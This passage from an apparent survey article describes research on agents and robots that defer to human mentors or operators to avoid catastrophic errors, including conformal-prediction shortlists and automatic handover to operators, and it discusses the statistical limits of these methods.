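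The kept models may sometimes share no acceptable action, and then the agent has to stop and ask. The rule could also limit an agent that would otherwise do better than people. The proposal remains untested because nobody has found a practical way to approximate the imitator. Several neural networks could replace the list of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same recordings could easily miss the same possibilities.

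### How little a learner can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make different assumptions about what the learner can know beforehand. They treat the payoff of each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, so many good rounds can't offset one disastrous one. They prove that without further assumptions, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

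However, if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of asking and the shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to learners that also have to earn reward. The learner mostly follows a standard algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes what the paper calls local generalisation, which roughly means that the right action in one state is informative about the right action in similar states. This assumption may not hold well at a level crossing, where a small red light changes the right action but little of the camera image.

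### Robots that ask for help

Recent robots that ask for help use simpler tests of uncertainty. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a trained policy proposes several possible movements. A second model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and judges which ones fit the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. The robot then builds a shortlist. If the list contains one movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, such as whether an object should go on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over and the robot learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this method was a 30% improvement over earlier ones that didn't calibrate the model's confidence.

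The shortlist comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses labelled test runs to decide how many options to include. It ensures that the list contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. The method doesn't need a correct model of the demonstrator, but the test runs must resemble later use. With fewer than 1/ε − 1 test runs, it can only meet the guarantee by listing every option. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes at least 999 labelled runs, and 1 in a million takes about a million. The guarantee is an average over situations, so a rare hazard could account for all of the permitted errors.

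*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares what a two-armed robot is about to do with what it did at similar-looking moments in successful runs. The comparison uses the worst match among the camera views and the less familiar of the two arm movements, so a good match in one view or arm can't hide a bad match in another. If the planned movement fails this comparison several times in a row, an operator takes over. The policy keeps proposing movements in the background and regains control once enough of them pass. On real tasks such as handling towels and fabric bags, the robot succeeded more often after retraining, and spent less time under human control, than when operators decided when to step in. Requiring several failures avoids needless interruptions but delays the handover, which matters if the first wrong movement does the damage.

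A robot can also learn when asking for help is worthwhile. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a policy on records of how helpful past interventions were and how well the robot performed alone. In simulation and in a study with real users, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. But a policy that learns to ask when help has usually been useful still relies on an average, and a disaster that help prevented once in 100,000 trips would hardly change that average.
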